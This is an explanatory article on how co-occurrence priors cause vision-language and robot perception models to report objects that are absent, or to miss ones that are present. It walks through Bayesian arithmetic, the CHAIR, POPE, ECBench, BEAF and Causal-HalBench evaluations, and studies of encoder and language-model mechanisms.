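# Co-occurrence priors and hallucinated objects in the perception of robots and other embodied agents

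## What a co-occurrence prior is and how it can create a false object

A co-occurrence prior is a learned expectation that an object is present because the things that usually accompany it are present. Most kitchens have a kettle, so a model trained on thousands of pictures of kitchens learns to treat a kettle as likely near a stove and a sink. This expectation is usually right and useful, but sometimes it leads the model to report a kettle when there is none. Researchers call this an object hallucination, which means reporting or acting on an object that is not in the scene.

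Suppose someone asks a household robot to tidy the kitchen. The camera shows a stove, a sink, some mugs and a dim, empty corner of the worktop. The robot's vision model lists the stove, sink and mugs, but also a kettle in the corner. The robot reaches for the kettle and closes its gripper on nothing. The kitchen setting alone led the model to list a kettle, since the camera works and nobody mentioned one.

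### The robot and its models

Such a robot, like a self-driving car, is an embodied agent, a system that perceives a physical or simulated place and acts in it. In *Safety in Embodied AI*, a survey of more than 500 papers, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) treat perception as the innermost layer of these systems because misidentifying an object distorts the agent's subsequent reasoning, plan and movements.

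A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Engineers usually build a VLA from an existing VLM, so the VLA can retain what the VLM learned about kitchens.

In one common design, a VLM turns the camera image into a description of the scene, a planner reads the description, and a controller carries out the plan. Pandey, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Vision-Language Scene Graphs Serve as Memory*, examined the first part of such a system in simulated homes. For every camera frame, a VLM listed the room, the visible objects and their positions relative to each other. Software then merged the lists into a memory of the whole walk. The model that later answered questions about the home received this memory and a blank image, so if the memory contained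 a kettle that was never there, the model had no picture to check it against.

The other common design goes directly from camera images to movements. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) writes it as a probability, π(Aₜ | Iₜ, ℓₜ, qₜ). Iₜ stands for the camera images at time t, ℓₜ for the instruction, qₜ for the state of the robot's body, and Aₜ for the next several movements. The formula includes no list of objects, so a false object shows up only in what the robot does, as when a VLA tested in *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) grasped at the place where a missing salad dressing usually stood.

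*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) studies mixed designs, in which a VLM plans and directs VLAs that control the robot's movements. The planner might issue the step "pick up the kettle", which a person can read, and the VLA that receives this step also gets the camera image.

### The prior as arithmetic

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to combine an expectation with evidence. In its odds form it reads:

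posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability that a kitchen has a kettle divided by the probability that it has none, before anyone looks. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the camera's view if a kettle is there divided by the probability of the same view if there isn't one. Multiplying the two gives the posterior odds, which are the odds an observer should assign to the kettle being there after looking.

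Suppose 70% of kitchens have a kettle, so the prior odds are 7 to 3. The view of the dim corner is twice as probable if there is no kettle, so the likelihood ratio is 1 to 2. Multiplying gives odds of 7 to 6, or a probability of 7/13, about 54%. A model that must answer yes or no therefore answers "yes", even though the image is evidence against a kettle. This is the better guess, because "yes" is right slightly more often than "no" among kitchens of this kind that produce this view. However, the downstream planner receives only the word "kettle", without the probability.

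If a clearer image favours absence by 10 to 1, the odds that the object is present fall to 7 to 30, a probability of 19%. The answer changes from "yes" to "no" once the image favours absence by more than 7 to 3, or about 2.3 to 1.

If the robot moves to homes where only 20% of kitchens have a kettle, the prior odds are 1 to 4. The same image, which favors "no kettle" by 2 to 1, lowers them to 1 to 8, so the correct probability is 11%. A robot that still uses the 70% figure from its training will compute 54%, say "yes", and be wrong about eight times in nine. A model with the right prior can also err by misweighing the image. Where 70% is correct, a model that treats 10-to-1 evidence against a kettle as 2-to-1 will report 54% instead of 19%. A prior therefore helps when it matches the place and the model weighs the evidence correctly, and misleads otherwise. Pictures from the actual homes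 would correct the 70% figure, but would not by themselves teach the model to weigh images better.

A moving robot gets many views of the same scene, and it would correct itself if it counted the prior only once. A second, independent view that favors absence 2:1 lowers the odds that the object is present from 7:6 to 7:12, and the answer becomes "no". If a pipeline instead queries the model afresh on every frame and counts votes, the prior enters every vote, so ten frames at 54% give ten "yes" votes. This may be part of the reason Pandey and colleagues found that requiring repeated sightings did not remove their model's persistent errors, though a model that misnames a real object will also repeat that error in the next frame.

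No VLM is known to carry out this calculation explicitly, and the rule is used here as a standard for comparison. In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to VLMs by dividing the image into the region that would hold the object and the surrounding context. They argue that the context settles the answer when the region gives weak evidence. They also point to scoring in training and testing that rewards guessing over admitting doubt. The statistics of the training data matter too. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2023) found that objects in hallucinated captions co-occurred more strongly than those in accurate captions.

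### Three causes of a false object

A model can report a kettle that is not there for reasons other than a co-occurrence prior. It may misperceive a shiny toaster as a kettle, or the request may be worded as if a kettle were present, which is called a presupposition. A sharper camera helps with misperception and a more neutral question helps with presupposition, but neither removes the prior.

In practice the causes are hard to separate, because the prior has more influence when the model's vision is poor. If the corner is so blurred that the view is equally probable with and without a kettle, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the model's estimate stays at 70%. To isolate the prior, researchers therefore edit images by changing one object and leaving the rest alone.

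Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, made an early attempt to separate the causes of hallucination. They compared captioning systems' errors with the predictions of two simpler models, one that predicted objects from the image alone and one that predicted the next word from the previous words alone. In one error, a system described a plate of broccoli as "broccoli and a fork". The image-only model predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while the word-only model ranked "fork" first. Systems that hallucinated more made errors closer to the word-only model's predictions, and the word "kitchen" often came shortly before a false "sink". So a prior can draw on the words a model has already written as well as on the objects in view. The systems also made some errors that didn't fit the scene, such as putting a bed in a bathroom.

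Counting false objects does not reveal their cause. In the simulated homes of Pandey and colleagues, 57% of the model's false reports named a type of object that appeared nowhere in the walk. A prior could explain these reports, but so could wrong names for real objects. The model often called a dining table a "table" or a "side table", and six types of furniture made up 61% of the false reports. With larger images and a fixed list of names, it still reported 2,339 false desks. The best fix was to rename "desk" to "dining table", so many of those desks were probably real tables. The model also reported 906 false cups, 94% of them on walks where no cup appeared. A prior could well lead it to report a cup in a kitchen, but it could also have misnamed a bowl.

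In *Do Embodied VLMs Actually Use Their Scene-Graph Memory?*, Garg, Pandey and colleagues (2026) used the same homes and found that the model listed a chair in about twice as many frames as showed one, even though the prompt had told it not to invent hidden objects.

Presuppositions are easier to spot because they are in the text. *PVFH-Bench* (2026) asks questions such as whether an absent object is to the left or right of a real one, and the correct answer rejects the premise. Robots meet the same problem in instructions. *VLN-NF* (2026) sends simulated agents to find a target that is not there, and notes that such instructions can make agents hallucinate a similar object or search indefinitely. It replaces the original target with a plausible alternative, so the wording and the prior both suggest that the target is present, and a failure alone does not show which one caused it. Allowing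 the agent to report "not found" is an obvious remedy, but the agent can then give up too early.

### The mirror error

The same prior can also make a model miss an object that is there. Suppose one bedroom in a hundred has a kettle on the floor, and the image is 20 times as likely if a kettle is there as if it is not. The prior odds of 1 to 99 become 20 to 99, a probability of 17%, so the model answers "no" even though the kettle is in plain view. For a robot that shares a room with a small child, missing a real object may be more dangerous than reporting a false one.

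Li, Ling and colleagues show both errors in GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in August 2025. In a picture of an office, it found the computer mouse but missed a prominent train. In a picture of a baseball field, it correctly said there was no car but reported a ball that was not there. Their test, ORIC-Bench, asks 1,000 questions about objects that are present but unexpected and 1,000 about objects that are absent but plausible. GPT-5 recognised 71% of the present objects and correctly rejected 89% of the absent ones, so on this test it missed objects more often than it invented them. The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-5, because the researchers used GPT-5 itself to select the present objects that seemed unlikely given a list of the other objects.

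Results by object size help separate failures to see an object from errors caused by expectations about the scene. On POPE, an older test whose objects mostly suit their scenes, GPT-5 found 94% of large objects and 78% of small ones. On ORIC-Bench, it found 84% and 68%. The rate was about 16 points lower for small objects on both tests, and about 10 points lower on ORIC-Bench for both sizes. The comparison is rough because the two tests ask about different objects. Still, large objects should be the easiest to see, so the drop in their rate suggests that expectation contributed to the misses.

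### CHAIR, POPE and the two error rates

Most work on the subject has relied on two measures, one from 2018 and one from 2023. Rohrbach and colleagues introduced the older one, CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), for image captions. Its main form measures the share of mentioned objects that are absent from the image. If a caption mentions a stove, a sink, a mug and a kettle, and only the kettle is absent, it scores 25%. A second form measures the share of captions that mention at least one absent object. In 2018, that share ranged from 7.4% to 17.7% on the standard test images.

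CHAIR is still in use; *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) scores captions with it. But its scores depend heavily on caption length. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) gave the VLM LLaVA two nearly equivalent instructions, one asking for a "short caption" and the other for a "brief description". With the second, the share of mentioned objects that were absent from the image rose from 10.5% to 18.8%, and the average length rose from 64 words to 91. CHAIR also doesn't penalise leaving out objects, so a caption that omits the real stove scores no worse for it.

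They proposed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) instead. It asks yes/no questions of the form "Is there a kettle in the image?", half of them about objects that are present. The absent objects come from three sets:

- random: any absent object
- popular: the absent objects that are most frequent in the image collection
- adversarial: the absent objects that most often occur together with the objects in the picture

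The adversarial set is the one aimed at co-occurrence.

Sensitivity and specificity together describe a system's answers better than a single score. When the task is to find hazards, sensitivity is the share of real hazards that the system flags, and specificity is the share of safe scenes that it clears. A specificity of 90% therefore means false alarms in 10% of safe scenes. On POPE, sensitivity is the share of present objects that get a "yes", and specificity is the share of absent objects that get a "no". One early model, MultiModal-GPT, answered "yes" to every question in the popular and adversarial sets. Its specificity was zero, but it still scored 66.7% on F1, the combined score that POPE reports as its main result.

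Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, published the answer counts of 17 later VLMs, from which both rates follow. Three of them show the range:

| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity, random | Specificity, popular | Specificity, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 93.5% | 96.0% | 84.7% | 75.9% |
| Ovis2-8B | 86.0% | 98.5% | 95.1% | 91.2% |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 79.7% | 99.3% | 96.9% | 95.7% |

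All three sets use the same images and the same questions about present objects, so the fall in specificity from left to right must come from the choice of absent objects. Frequency alone causes part of the fall, as the popular column shows, and the further drop in the adversarial column is roughly the added effect of co-occurrence. The models also differ in how readily they answer "yes". Of the three, InternVL2.5-26B correctly reports the most present objects but also falsely reports the most absent ones.

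Labelling mistakes make these figures somewhat less accurate. Neuhaus and Hein rechecked all 500 images and found that 9.3% of the objects labelled present were absent, while a few labelled absent were present. With corrected labels, the share of absent objects for which InternVL2.5-26B wrongly answers "yes" rises from 4% to about 7% in the random set and falls from 20% to about 18% in the other two sets combined, so the gap is smaller but remains. Many models now exceed 90% on both rates, which makes it hard to tell good models apart with POPE, and Neuhaus and Hein recommend adding tests with harder absent objects.

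## How models learn which objects go together

The two main parts of a typical VLM are a vision encoder, which turns the image into lists of numbers, and a language model, which turns those numbers and the user's question into text. Either part can learn the object pairings that make POPE's adversarial questions hard.

Many VLMs use an encoder called CLIP, which learns from images and captions collected from the web. Training adjusts CLIP until the numbers it produces for each picture match those for its own caption better than those for other captions. If many captions that mention a stove also mention a kettle, an encoder that shifts every picture of a stove slightly towards "kettle" will match more pictures to their captions, including pictures where the kettle is tiny or half hidden. Training discourages this shortcut only if the data include enough pictures of stoves without kettles.

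The language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It computes p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, v), the probability of the next token yₜ given the tokens so far and the encoded image v. Training raises the probability of whatever token comes next in the example text. After "a kitchen with a stove and a", the next word is often "kettle", so the model can do well in training by guessing from the text alone. It can therefore report a kettle that isn't there either because v already makes "kettle" more likely or because the preceding words do.

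### Measuring how strongly two objects go together

The simplest measure is the conditional co-occurrence probability, P(B | A), which is the share of pictures containing A that also contain B. Suppose a collection has 1,000 pictures, of which 200 show a stove, 50 show a kettle and 40 show both. Then:

P(stove | kettle) = 40/50 = 80%

P(kettle | stove) = 40/200 = 20%

The two values differ because stoves are more common than kettles in this collection. A model trained on these pictures would be more likely to hallucinate a stove in a picture of a kettle than a kettle in a picture of a stove.

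A conditional probability can also be high when two objects have nothing to do with each other. If 95% of the pictures show a wall, P(wall | kettle) will be about 95% even if kettles are no more common near walls than elsewhere. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing how often two objects appear together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(A, B) = log₂ [P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))]

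In the example, 4% of the pictures show both a stove and a kettle. If the two were unrelated, the figure would be 20% × 5% = 1%. The actual figure is 4 times as high, so the PMI is log₂ 4 = 2. A PMI of zero means no association, and a negative PMI means that the objects appear together less often than they would by chance. PMI is the same in both directions because each object makes the other 4 times as likely. A stove raises the probability of a kettle from 5% to 20%, and a kettle raises the probability of a stove from 20% to 80%.

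In *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, Qu and Xie (2025) calculated PMI for the captions of LAION-400M, a public set of 400 million image-caption pairs. They kept the 21,718 words that occurred more than 10,000 times. Counting words is far easier than labelling every object in 400 million images, but captions are an imperfect record of what pictures show because people rarely mention things like the floor.

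An earlier measure, CoScore, applies to a single caption. Zhou and colleagues introduced it in 2023 for the comparison described in the previous section:

CoScore = Σᵢ Σⱼ |S(oᵢ) ∩ S(oⱼ)| / (|S(oᵢ)| + |S(oⱼ)|)

oᵢ is each false object in the caption, oⱼ is each other object in it, and S(o) is the set of descriptions that mention object o. If we treat the invented counts above as counts of descriptions, a false kettle in a caption with a real stove adds 40/(50 + 200) = 0.16. Two objects that always appear together would add 0.5.

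Zhou and colleagues had MiniGPT-4, an early VLM, describe 5,000 images from COCO, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Captions with hallucinations had higher CoScores, but this result is now mainly of historical interest because the measure has two weaknesses. CoScore is a sum, so it grows with the number of objects in a caption, and longer captions contain more false objects anyway. The first sum also covers only false objects, so the formula as written gives every accurate caption a score of zero. They describe no separate rule for accurate captions, so the size of the difference is hard to interpret.

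### False objects in scanned rooms

Some models for robots take a point cloud as input instead of a photograph. A point cloud is a set of points in space that records the shape of a room, usually from a depth camera. In *Understanding and Evaluating Hallucinations in 3D Visual Language Models*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested two such models, LL3DA and 3D-LLM, on ScanNet, a collection of 1,513 scans of indoor scenes. When the models described a scene, only 36% of the objects LL3DA named and 23% of those 3D-LLM named matched the scene's labels.

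For each type of object, the researchers counted how often a model reported it in scenes that didn't contain it. They compared this hallucination rate with the object's frequency in the dataset and with P(B | A), the probability that object B is present given that A is. Both tended to be higher for the objects that the models hallucinated most. The researchers give the example of bathrooms, where toilets, sinks and toilet paper appear together so regularly that a model can score well in training by naming all three after detecting one, without checking the point cloud for the others.

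This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is only a correlation. The floor appears in 1,506 of the 1,513 scenes, the wall in 1,473 and the door in 1,015. P(floor | A) is therefore close to 100% for almost any object A, and the PMI of "floor" with any other object can be at most log₂(1,513/1,506), or about 0.007. A model that named a floor in every room, whatever else was there, would produce the same pattern. The training questions and answers probably also mention common objects more often, which would strengthen this tendency. The hallucination rate for floors is also unreliable, because at most seven scenes lack one. A better test would compare objects that are equally common but differ in how strongly they co-occur with the other objects in the room.

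Peng and colleagues also inverted questions about position, asking, for example, what was to the right of a table and then what was to its left. LL3DA gave the same or nearly the same answer in 56% of cases, and 3D-LLM in 52%. Some of these answers may have been right, since a table can have chairs on both sides, but the rate suggests that the words "left" and "right" often did not affect the models' answers. The test provides little evidence about co-occurrence, because it did not check whether the repeated answer was an object that usually accompanies the one in the question.

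Another test paired the same question with a different room. The models' answers about colour stayed the same in 62% to 63% of cases, compared with 30% to 33% for questions about direction. Tables in the training data are usually black, white or brown, so a model can guess a table's colour without using information about the room. This is a similar prior, but it links an object to its usual colour instead of to the objects usually found with it. Here too, some repeated answers could be correct, because two rooms can both have a brown table.

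### ECBench and video from a robot's viewpoint

*ECBench* (Dang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tests understanding of what a robot sees as it moves through a place. It contains 386 RGB-D videos, which record both colour and depth, and 4,324 question-answer pairs. The questions cover 30 abilities, such as counting objects, judging distances and recalling the robot's route. Simulated robots recorded 111 of the videos while searching for objects or answering questions in virtual homes. These videos include the robots' pauses and hesitations, which videos filmed by people usually lack.

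In video, an object may be visible for only a second, from an odd angle or behind something else, which gives the prior more influence. The model must also remember what it saw earlier. Absence is harder to establish too, because a question about a photograph concerns only what is in the frame, while a robot can conclude that a kitchen has no kettle only after looking everywhere one could stand. But further views can correct a first impression. Depth could also help, for instance by distinguishing a real kettle from a picture of one, although the VLMs that Dang and colleagues tested could not use it.

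ECBench has 534 questions about hallucination, in two groups. The first tests over-confidence in common sense, with scenes that defy expectations. It includes "co-occurrence countersense", where the researchers put unrelated objects together or separated objects that usually go together. One question is whether there are toiletries on a bed, and the answer is yes. Another is whether a kitchen contains any ping-pong paddles. It does, but GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered no. The second group tests over-confidence in the user's words, with questions that refer to missing, wrongly described or ambiguous objects. Many of these contain a presupposition. For example, one is about whether a football is under the desk or next to the sofa, but the room has no football.

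To remove questions that a model could answer without looking, the researchers had GPT-4o answer every question six times without the video. They rewrote the questions it consistently got right and repeated the process three times. The final scores are out of 100:

| | All questions | Common sense | User's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.0 | 96.9 | 82.7 |
| GPT-4o, 32 frames | 50.4 | 57.0 | 7.7 |
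| GPT-4o, 8 frames | 46.0 | 45.7 | 9.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B, 20 frames | 44.6 | 42.4 | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o, no video | 24.1 | 5.4 | 1.8 |

Giving GPT-4o 32 frames instead of 8 raised its common-sense score by 11 points but did not help with misleading questions. This fits the earlier point that priors and presuppositions need different remedies. Part of the gain may have come simply from including frames that show the relevant object, which a set of eight can miss.

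On the co-occurrence questions alone, GPT-4o scored 66, and three other models scored between 29 and 41. ECBench's scores combine hallucinations, such as reporting a toothbrush holder because a toothbrush is nearby, with the opposite error described earlier, such as failing to notice the toiletries on the bed. They therefore do not show how often the models report false objects. All these models date from 2024, so their scores do not describe current systems.

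### From pairs of objects to relations

A scene can also suggest a relation that is not there. Wu, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating and Analyzing Relationship Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models*, wrote 11,651 yes/no questions about relations between objects, such as whether a person is riding a bike. They described three ways in which relations co-occur:

- Two relations can go together. In COCO captions, a man who swings a bat often also stands in dirt. Shown a person holding a hair dryer without using it, the VLM LLaVA-1.5 answered that she was drying her hair.
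- A subject can go with a relation, as a chef goes with cooking. For a picture of a cat in a football kit with a ball, LLaVA-1.5 wrongly agreed that a football player was kicking the ball, but answered correctly when the question was about a cat.
- A relation can go with an object. LLaVA-1.5 had trouble telling a person riding a bike from a person walking one, but could easily tell a bike from a motorbike.

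In each of these groups, the model was more likely to report a false relation if that relation often accompanied what was in the picture. LLaVA-1.5 was also less accurate on relations (71%) than on objects (78%). Wu and colleagues think the training text is partly responsible. The 591,753 COCO captions contain about 2.1 million object words but only 760,000 relation words, and 97,522 captions have no relation word. A model therefore gets much less training in distinguishing "riding" from "walking" than in distinguishing a bike from a motorbike. The relation often determines what a robot should do, for example when a person is cutting with a knife rather than just holding it.

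*HalLoc* (2025) extends the idea to attributes and scene types. VLMs also did poorly on its yes/no questions about attributes and scenes that often occur together.

### The vision encoder

Researchers disagree about which part of a VLM causes these associations to produce hallucinated objects. Most of the evidence comes from small open models such as LLaVA-1.5, because the work requires access to a model's internals.

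The best evidence that the encoder matters comes from Qu and Xie, who tested CLIP on its own, without a language model to generate answers. They chose 200,000 pairs of concepts with a wide range of PMI values and generated an image for each pair. CLIP then had to identify one of the two objects. Its accuracy had a correlation of 0.97 with the pair's PMI and was 14 percentage points higher for the top 5% of pairs than for the bottom 5%. CLIP was thus worse at recognising a familiar object when it appeared with something it rarely accompanies. A much larger version of CLIP reduced the gap only slightly, from 14.8 points to 13.4.

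The image generator might have drawn unusual pairs less well, so Qu and Xie repeated the test with real photographs. They pasted a small picture of a second object at a random place in each photograph, covering at most a tenth of the image. CLIP was still about 10 points less accurate at recognizing the main object when the two objects rarely appeared together in the captions, with a correlation of 0.75.

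The frequency of individual objects matters as well as the frequency of pairings. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) found that how well CLIP handled objects that had never appeared together in its training data depended on how often each had appeared separately.

PMI still correlated with accuracy when Qu and Xie put CLIP inside LLaVA, at 0.70 and 0.62 on two sets of questions about images. LLaVA also tended to answer "yes" when a question combined concepts with high PMI, regardless of the correct answer. These associations may have come from CLIP, but LLaVA's language model could also have learned the same pairings from its training text.

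Other papers attribute hallucinated objects to different problems in the encoder. *SHIELD* (2025) argues that encoders give too much weight to patterns that were frequent in training, and can represent common objects even when the input is meaningless. *SDCD* (2026) argues that they rely on local texture and neglect overall shape. A patch of shiny metal could then count as evidence for a kettle. Both mechanisms could produce hallucinated objects, but neither requires the model to have learned which objects occur together.

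*Beyond Language Priors* (2026) reports that LLaVA-1.5 reached 82.2% accuracy on POPE when given a weaker encoder and 86.4% when given a stronger one. This shows that the quality of the visual evidence affects hallucination, but not that the prior is in the encoder, because by Bayes' rule clearer evidence reduces errors wherever the prior comes from.

The opposing evidence suggests that the encoder often captures the right information but the rest of the model fails to use it. *NoLan* (2026) examined cases in which LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated an object and found that the output of its CLIP encoder alone was enough to predict accurately whether the object was present. However, the cases came from POPE's random set, where the absent objects need not fit the scene, so the result is weaker evidence about objects strongly associated with the scene.

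### Clusters of image tokens

Some newer VLMs convert an image into tokens from a fixed list, much as they do with text. Chameleon, for example, has 8,192 image tokens. Each token can stand for a small piece of many different things, and some tokens regularly appear together. In *Image Tokens Matter*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025) asked whether the tokens in an image can trigger other tokens that usually appear with them.

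They first used labelled photographs to group the tokens into clusters, counting two tokens as strongly linked if they often appeared close together or within the outline of the same object. They then had the VLM Janus-Pro-7B describe 1,000 images. For each image, they found the cluster that supplied the most tokens and divided that cluster's tokens into those present in the image and those absent from it. They then checked which objects each set of tokens usually represented. The absent tokens matched the model's hallucinated objects 5 to 10 percentage points more often than the present tokens did.

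Wang and colleagues then subtracted the influence of the absent tokens from the model's internal representation of the image while the model was writing. On one test, the share of Janus-Pro's responses with a hallucinated object fell from 19.3% to 10.4%. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the hallucination rate fell when the researchers changed the suspected cause.

It is still somewhat unclear what the clusters represent. Tokens within one object's outline are likely to be parts of that object, such as a kettle's spout and handle, so a cluster may partly reflect what a kettle looks like rather than what usually stands beside it. The method also does not apply directly to models like LLaVA, which have no fixed list of image tokens.

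### The language model

*Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (2025, not the similarly titled paper by Zhou and colleagues) traces the problem to the language model's output layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into a score for each possible next word. The researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to detect from those numbers whether an object was present. The probes were more than 95% accurate, even when the researchers had masked objects in the image. Yet the output layer gave higher scores to absent objects that often accompany the visible ones. The paper's examples include "TV" and "laptop".

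A probe can overstate what a model uses, because researchers train it to find one kind of information. The results therefore show that information about the object is available inside the model, and that the output layer still gives likely companions higher scores. They do not rule out that the encoder contributed to those scores.

Shen, Wu and Rajan (2026), in *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens*, measured how much each word depends on the image. They compared the probability of a token given the clean image with its probability given a version almost covered in noise:

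d = (p_clean − p_noisy) / max(p_clean, p_noisy)

If "kettle" has a probability of 0.60 with the clean image and 0.50 with the noisy one, d is 0.17. Shen and colleagues classed tokens with d between −0.25 and 0.25 as barely affected by the image. In LLaVA-1.5's descriptions of 500 photographs, most hallucinated objects were in this class, and they were often part of a common pairing. About 95% of hallucinations came within three tokens of a barely affected token, but only about half came within three tokens of one that depended strongly on the image. The researchers concluded that these errors come mainly from text generation rather than poor vision.

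The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest. The image barely affected most tokens of any kind, including most correctly named objects. The comparison also keeps the earlier words of the description fixed. If the model has already written "a kitchen with a stove" after seeing the clean image, those words still make "kettle" likely when noise replaces the image. A low d therefore shows that the image added little at that step, although it may have influenced the word through the earlier text.

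Presuppositions appear to work through a different mechanism. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested three VLMs with prompts such as a request to describe four waterlilies in a picture of three. It traced the errors to a few attention heads, components that carry information between positions in the input. Disabling three to ten heads per model reduced the share of answers that repeated the false number from 43–64% to 1–10%, but changed accuracy on POPE by at most one percentage point. If those heads were also a major cause of the false objects in POPE, disabling them should have improved accuracy more.

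Some evidence also suggests that both vision and language contribute to the remaining errors. Wang and colleagues combined their edit of the image tokens with OPERA, an existing method that changes how the language model chooses its words. On one test, 46.2% of Chameleon's responses contained a hallucinated object. OPERA alone reduced this to 39.6%, the image-token edit alone to 38.6%, and the two together to 33.5%. If the two methods removed errors independently, the expected figure would be 33.1%, so they seem to address largely different errors. A more decisive experiment, which none of these studies ran, would change how often objects appear together in the encoder's training data but not in the language model's, and then do the reverse.

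## Measuring the prior by removing or replacing objects in images

When a model reports a kettle that isn't there, an error count cannot show whether the cause was a nearby stove, a toaster mistaken for a kettle, or a general tendency to answer "yes". Correct answers are ambiguous too, because a model that reports a kettle in every kitchen, regardless of whether one is visible, will still be correct whenever there is one.

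Counterfactual images, which change one thing and keep the rest the same, can separate some of these causes. Erasing a real kettle but keeping the stove changes the visual evidence without changing the prior odds, so a model that weighs the evidence properly should usually switch from "yes" to "no". If a model reports a kettle in an empty corner and stops when the stove is replaced, the stove was probably part of the reason, since the edit changed the expectation of a kettle but not the view of the corner.

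### Removing the object itself

*BEAF* (Moon, Nam and colleagues, 2024) edited 500 photographs from COCO to make 1,727 new versions, each with one type of object removed. It tested six models with the same yes/no questions about the original and edited images. LLaVA-1.5-13B answered 74.9% of all the questions correctly. But when asked about the removed object, it still answered "yes" after 72.0% of the removals, and switched from a correct "yes" to a correct "no" after only 24.3%. The overall accuracy doesn't reflect this because most of the questions are about other objects. Shikra, the best of the six models, switched correctly after 52.7% of the removals, perhaps because its training includes the locations of objects.

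A general bias toward answering "yes" explains some but not all of these errors. The published precision and recall imply that LLaVA-1.5-13B also answered "yes" for roughly 30% of the objects that had never been in the photograph. The rate for removed objects was more than twice as high. Co-occurrence is one possible reason, since a removed object tends to fit its scene better than the never-present objects in a test.

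Another possible reason is that editing leaves traces. The software that erased the objects did not erase their shadows, and it sometimes left fragments such as a cat's tail. A model that reports a cat because the tail is visible is responding to the image, so its error is not evidence about priors. Moon and colleagues had annotators clean up such images by hand. They also used CLIP to score how well the edited region matched the name of the removed object. The score fell from 53.7 to 47.9, but they give no score for an object that was never there, so it is hard to tell how complete the removal was.

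He, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, also found that models often still claim to see removed objects. They attribute this to training that gives models little guidance about absent objects. This explanation differs from co-occurrence because a model that has rarely practised saying "no" would make the error whatever else was in the scene. A benchmark in *HII-DPO* (2026) measures how often models claim that a masked object is present. It keeps only images that made several models hallucinate, so its rates are useful for comparing models on hard cases but not for estimating how often they hallucinate in ordinary scenes.

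Removing one object can also change a model's answers about the others. After a couch was removed from one photograph, Shikra began to answer wrongly about a book. LLaVA-1.5-13B's answers about untouched objects switched between right and wrong in 6.4% of cases. Some of these changes may be noise, but they are closer to a test of co-occurrence because the edit did not touch the object in the question.

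### Replacing a companion

*Causal-HalBench* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests models with such changes. One edited picture shows a bear on skis where a skier might be. Some models may fail to recognise the skis because there is no person.

They describe the problem with a causal graph of four variables: the image X, the question Q, the answer Y and the co-occurrence bias C (the object pairings that were common in training). Arrows run from X and Q to Y, because the answer should depend on the image and the question. Arrows also run from C to X and Y, because ordinary photographs contain the usual pairings and the model has learned to expect them. This makes C a confounder, a common cause that links two things even where neither affects the other. When a model correctly reports skis in a photograph of a skier, the answer may have come through X → Y, because the skis are visible, or through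 X ← C → Y, because people on snow usually have skis.

Editing the picture cuts the arrow from C to X, because the researchers now decide what the picture contains. They write the edit as do(X = x_cf), where x_cf is the counterfactual image, and define its average causal effect as:

ACE = E[Y | do(X = x_cf), Q] − E[Y | X, Q]

Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so each E is an accuracy. The effect is accuracy on the edited pictures minus accuracy on the originals.

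The experiment is less decisive than it looks in the graph. After training, C can influence an answer only through the model's weights, which the edit does not change. The snow, the slope and the ski lift also remain in the picture. The experiment therefore measures how much one companion object contributes to the answer, which may be much less than the effect of the whole scene.

To make the images, the researchers picked a target object in a COCO photograph, such as the skier, and a contextual object that often accompanies it, such as the skis. They listed objects that rarely appear with the contextual object. Gemini, Google's VLM, chose a suitable replacement from the list, and an image generator painted it over the target. After manual filtering they had 757 original photographs, 1,387 edited ones and 9,709 pairs of an image and a question. They used three measures:

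- Contextual object accuracy change is the drop in accuracy on the contextual object, which is in both pictures.
- Absent object accuracy change is the rise in accuracy on absent objects that usually accompany the target. With the skier gone, a model should be less inclined to report, say, a pair of goggles.
- Counterfactual object hallucination rate is the share of replacement objects that the model fails to report. Despite its name, it counts misses.

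The table gives error rates for six of the nine models, with the rate for the original photographs before the arrow and the rate for the edited ones after it.

| Model | Contextual objects missed | Absent objects reported | Replacements missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 9.0% → 14.4% | 24.8% → 14.6% | 7.4% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 11.1% → 13.9% | 27.6% → 20.5% | 29.3% |
| LLaVA-NEXT-8B | 9.1% → 13.6% | 18.9% → 17.8% | 6.8% |
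| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.0% → 31.8% | 2.4% → 1.9% | 27.3% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% → 24.5% | 9.0% → 7.5% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 18.1% → 26.2% | 12.6% → 12.3% | 21.4% |

The middle column concerns false objects. When the companion disappeared, accuracy on absent objects rose by 0.2 to 10.2 points across the nine models. For five of them the rise was 1.1 points or less, so one companion made little difference to most of the models. Kimi-VL-A3B was the exception. Its false reports fell by about two fifths, so a single object was responsible for a large part of them.

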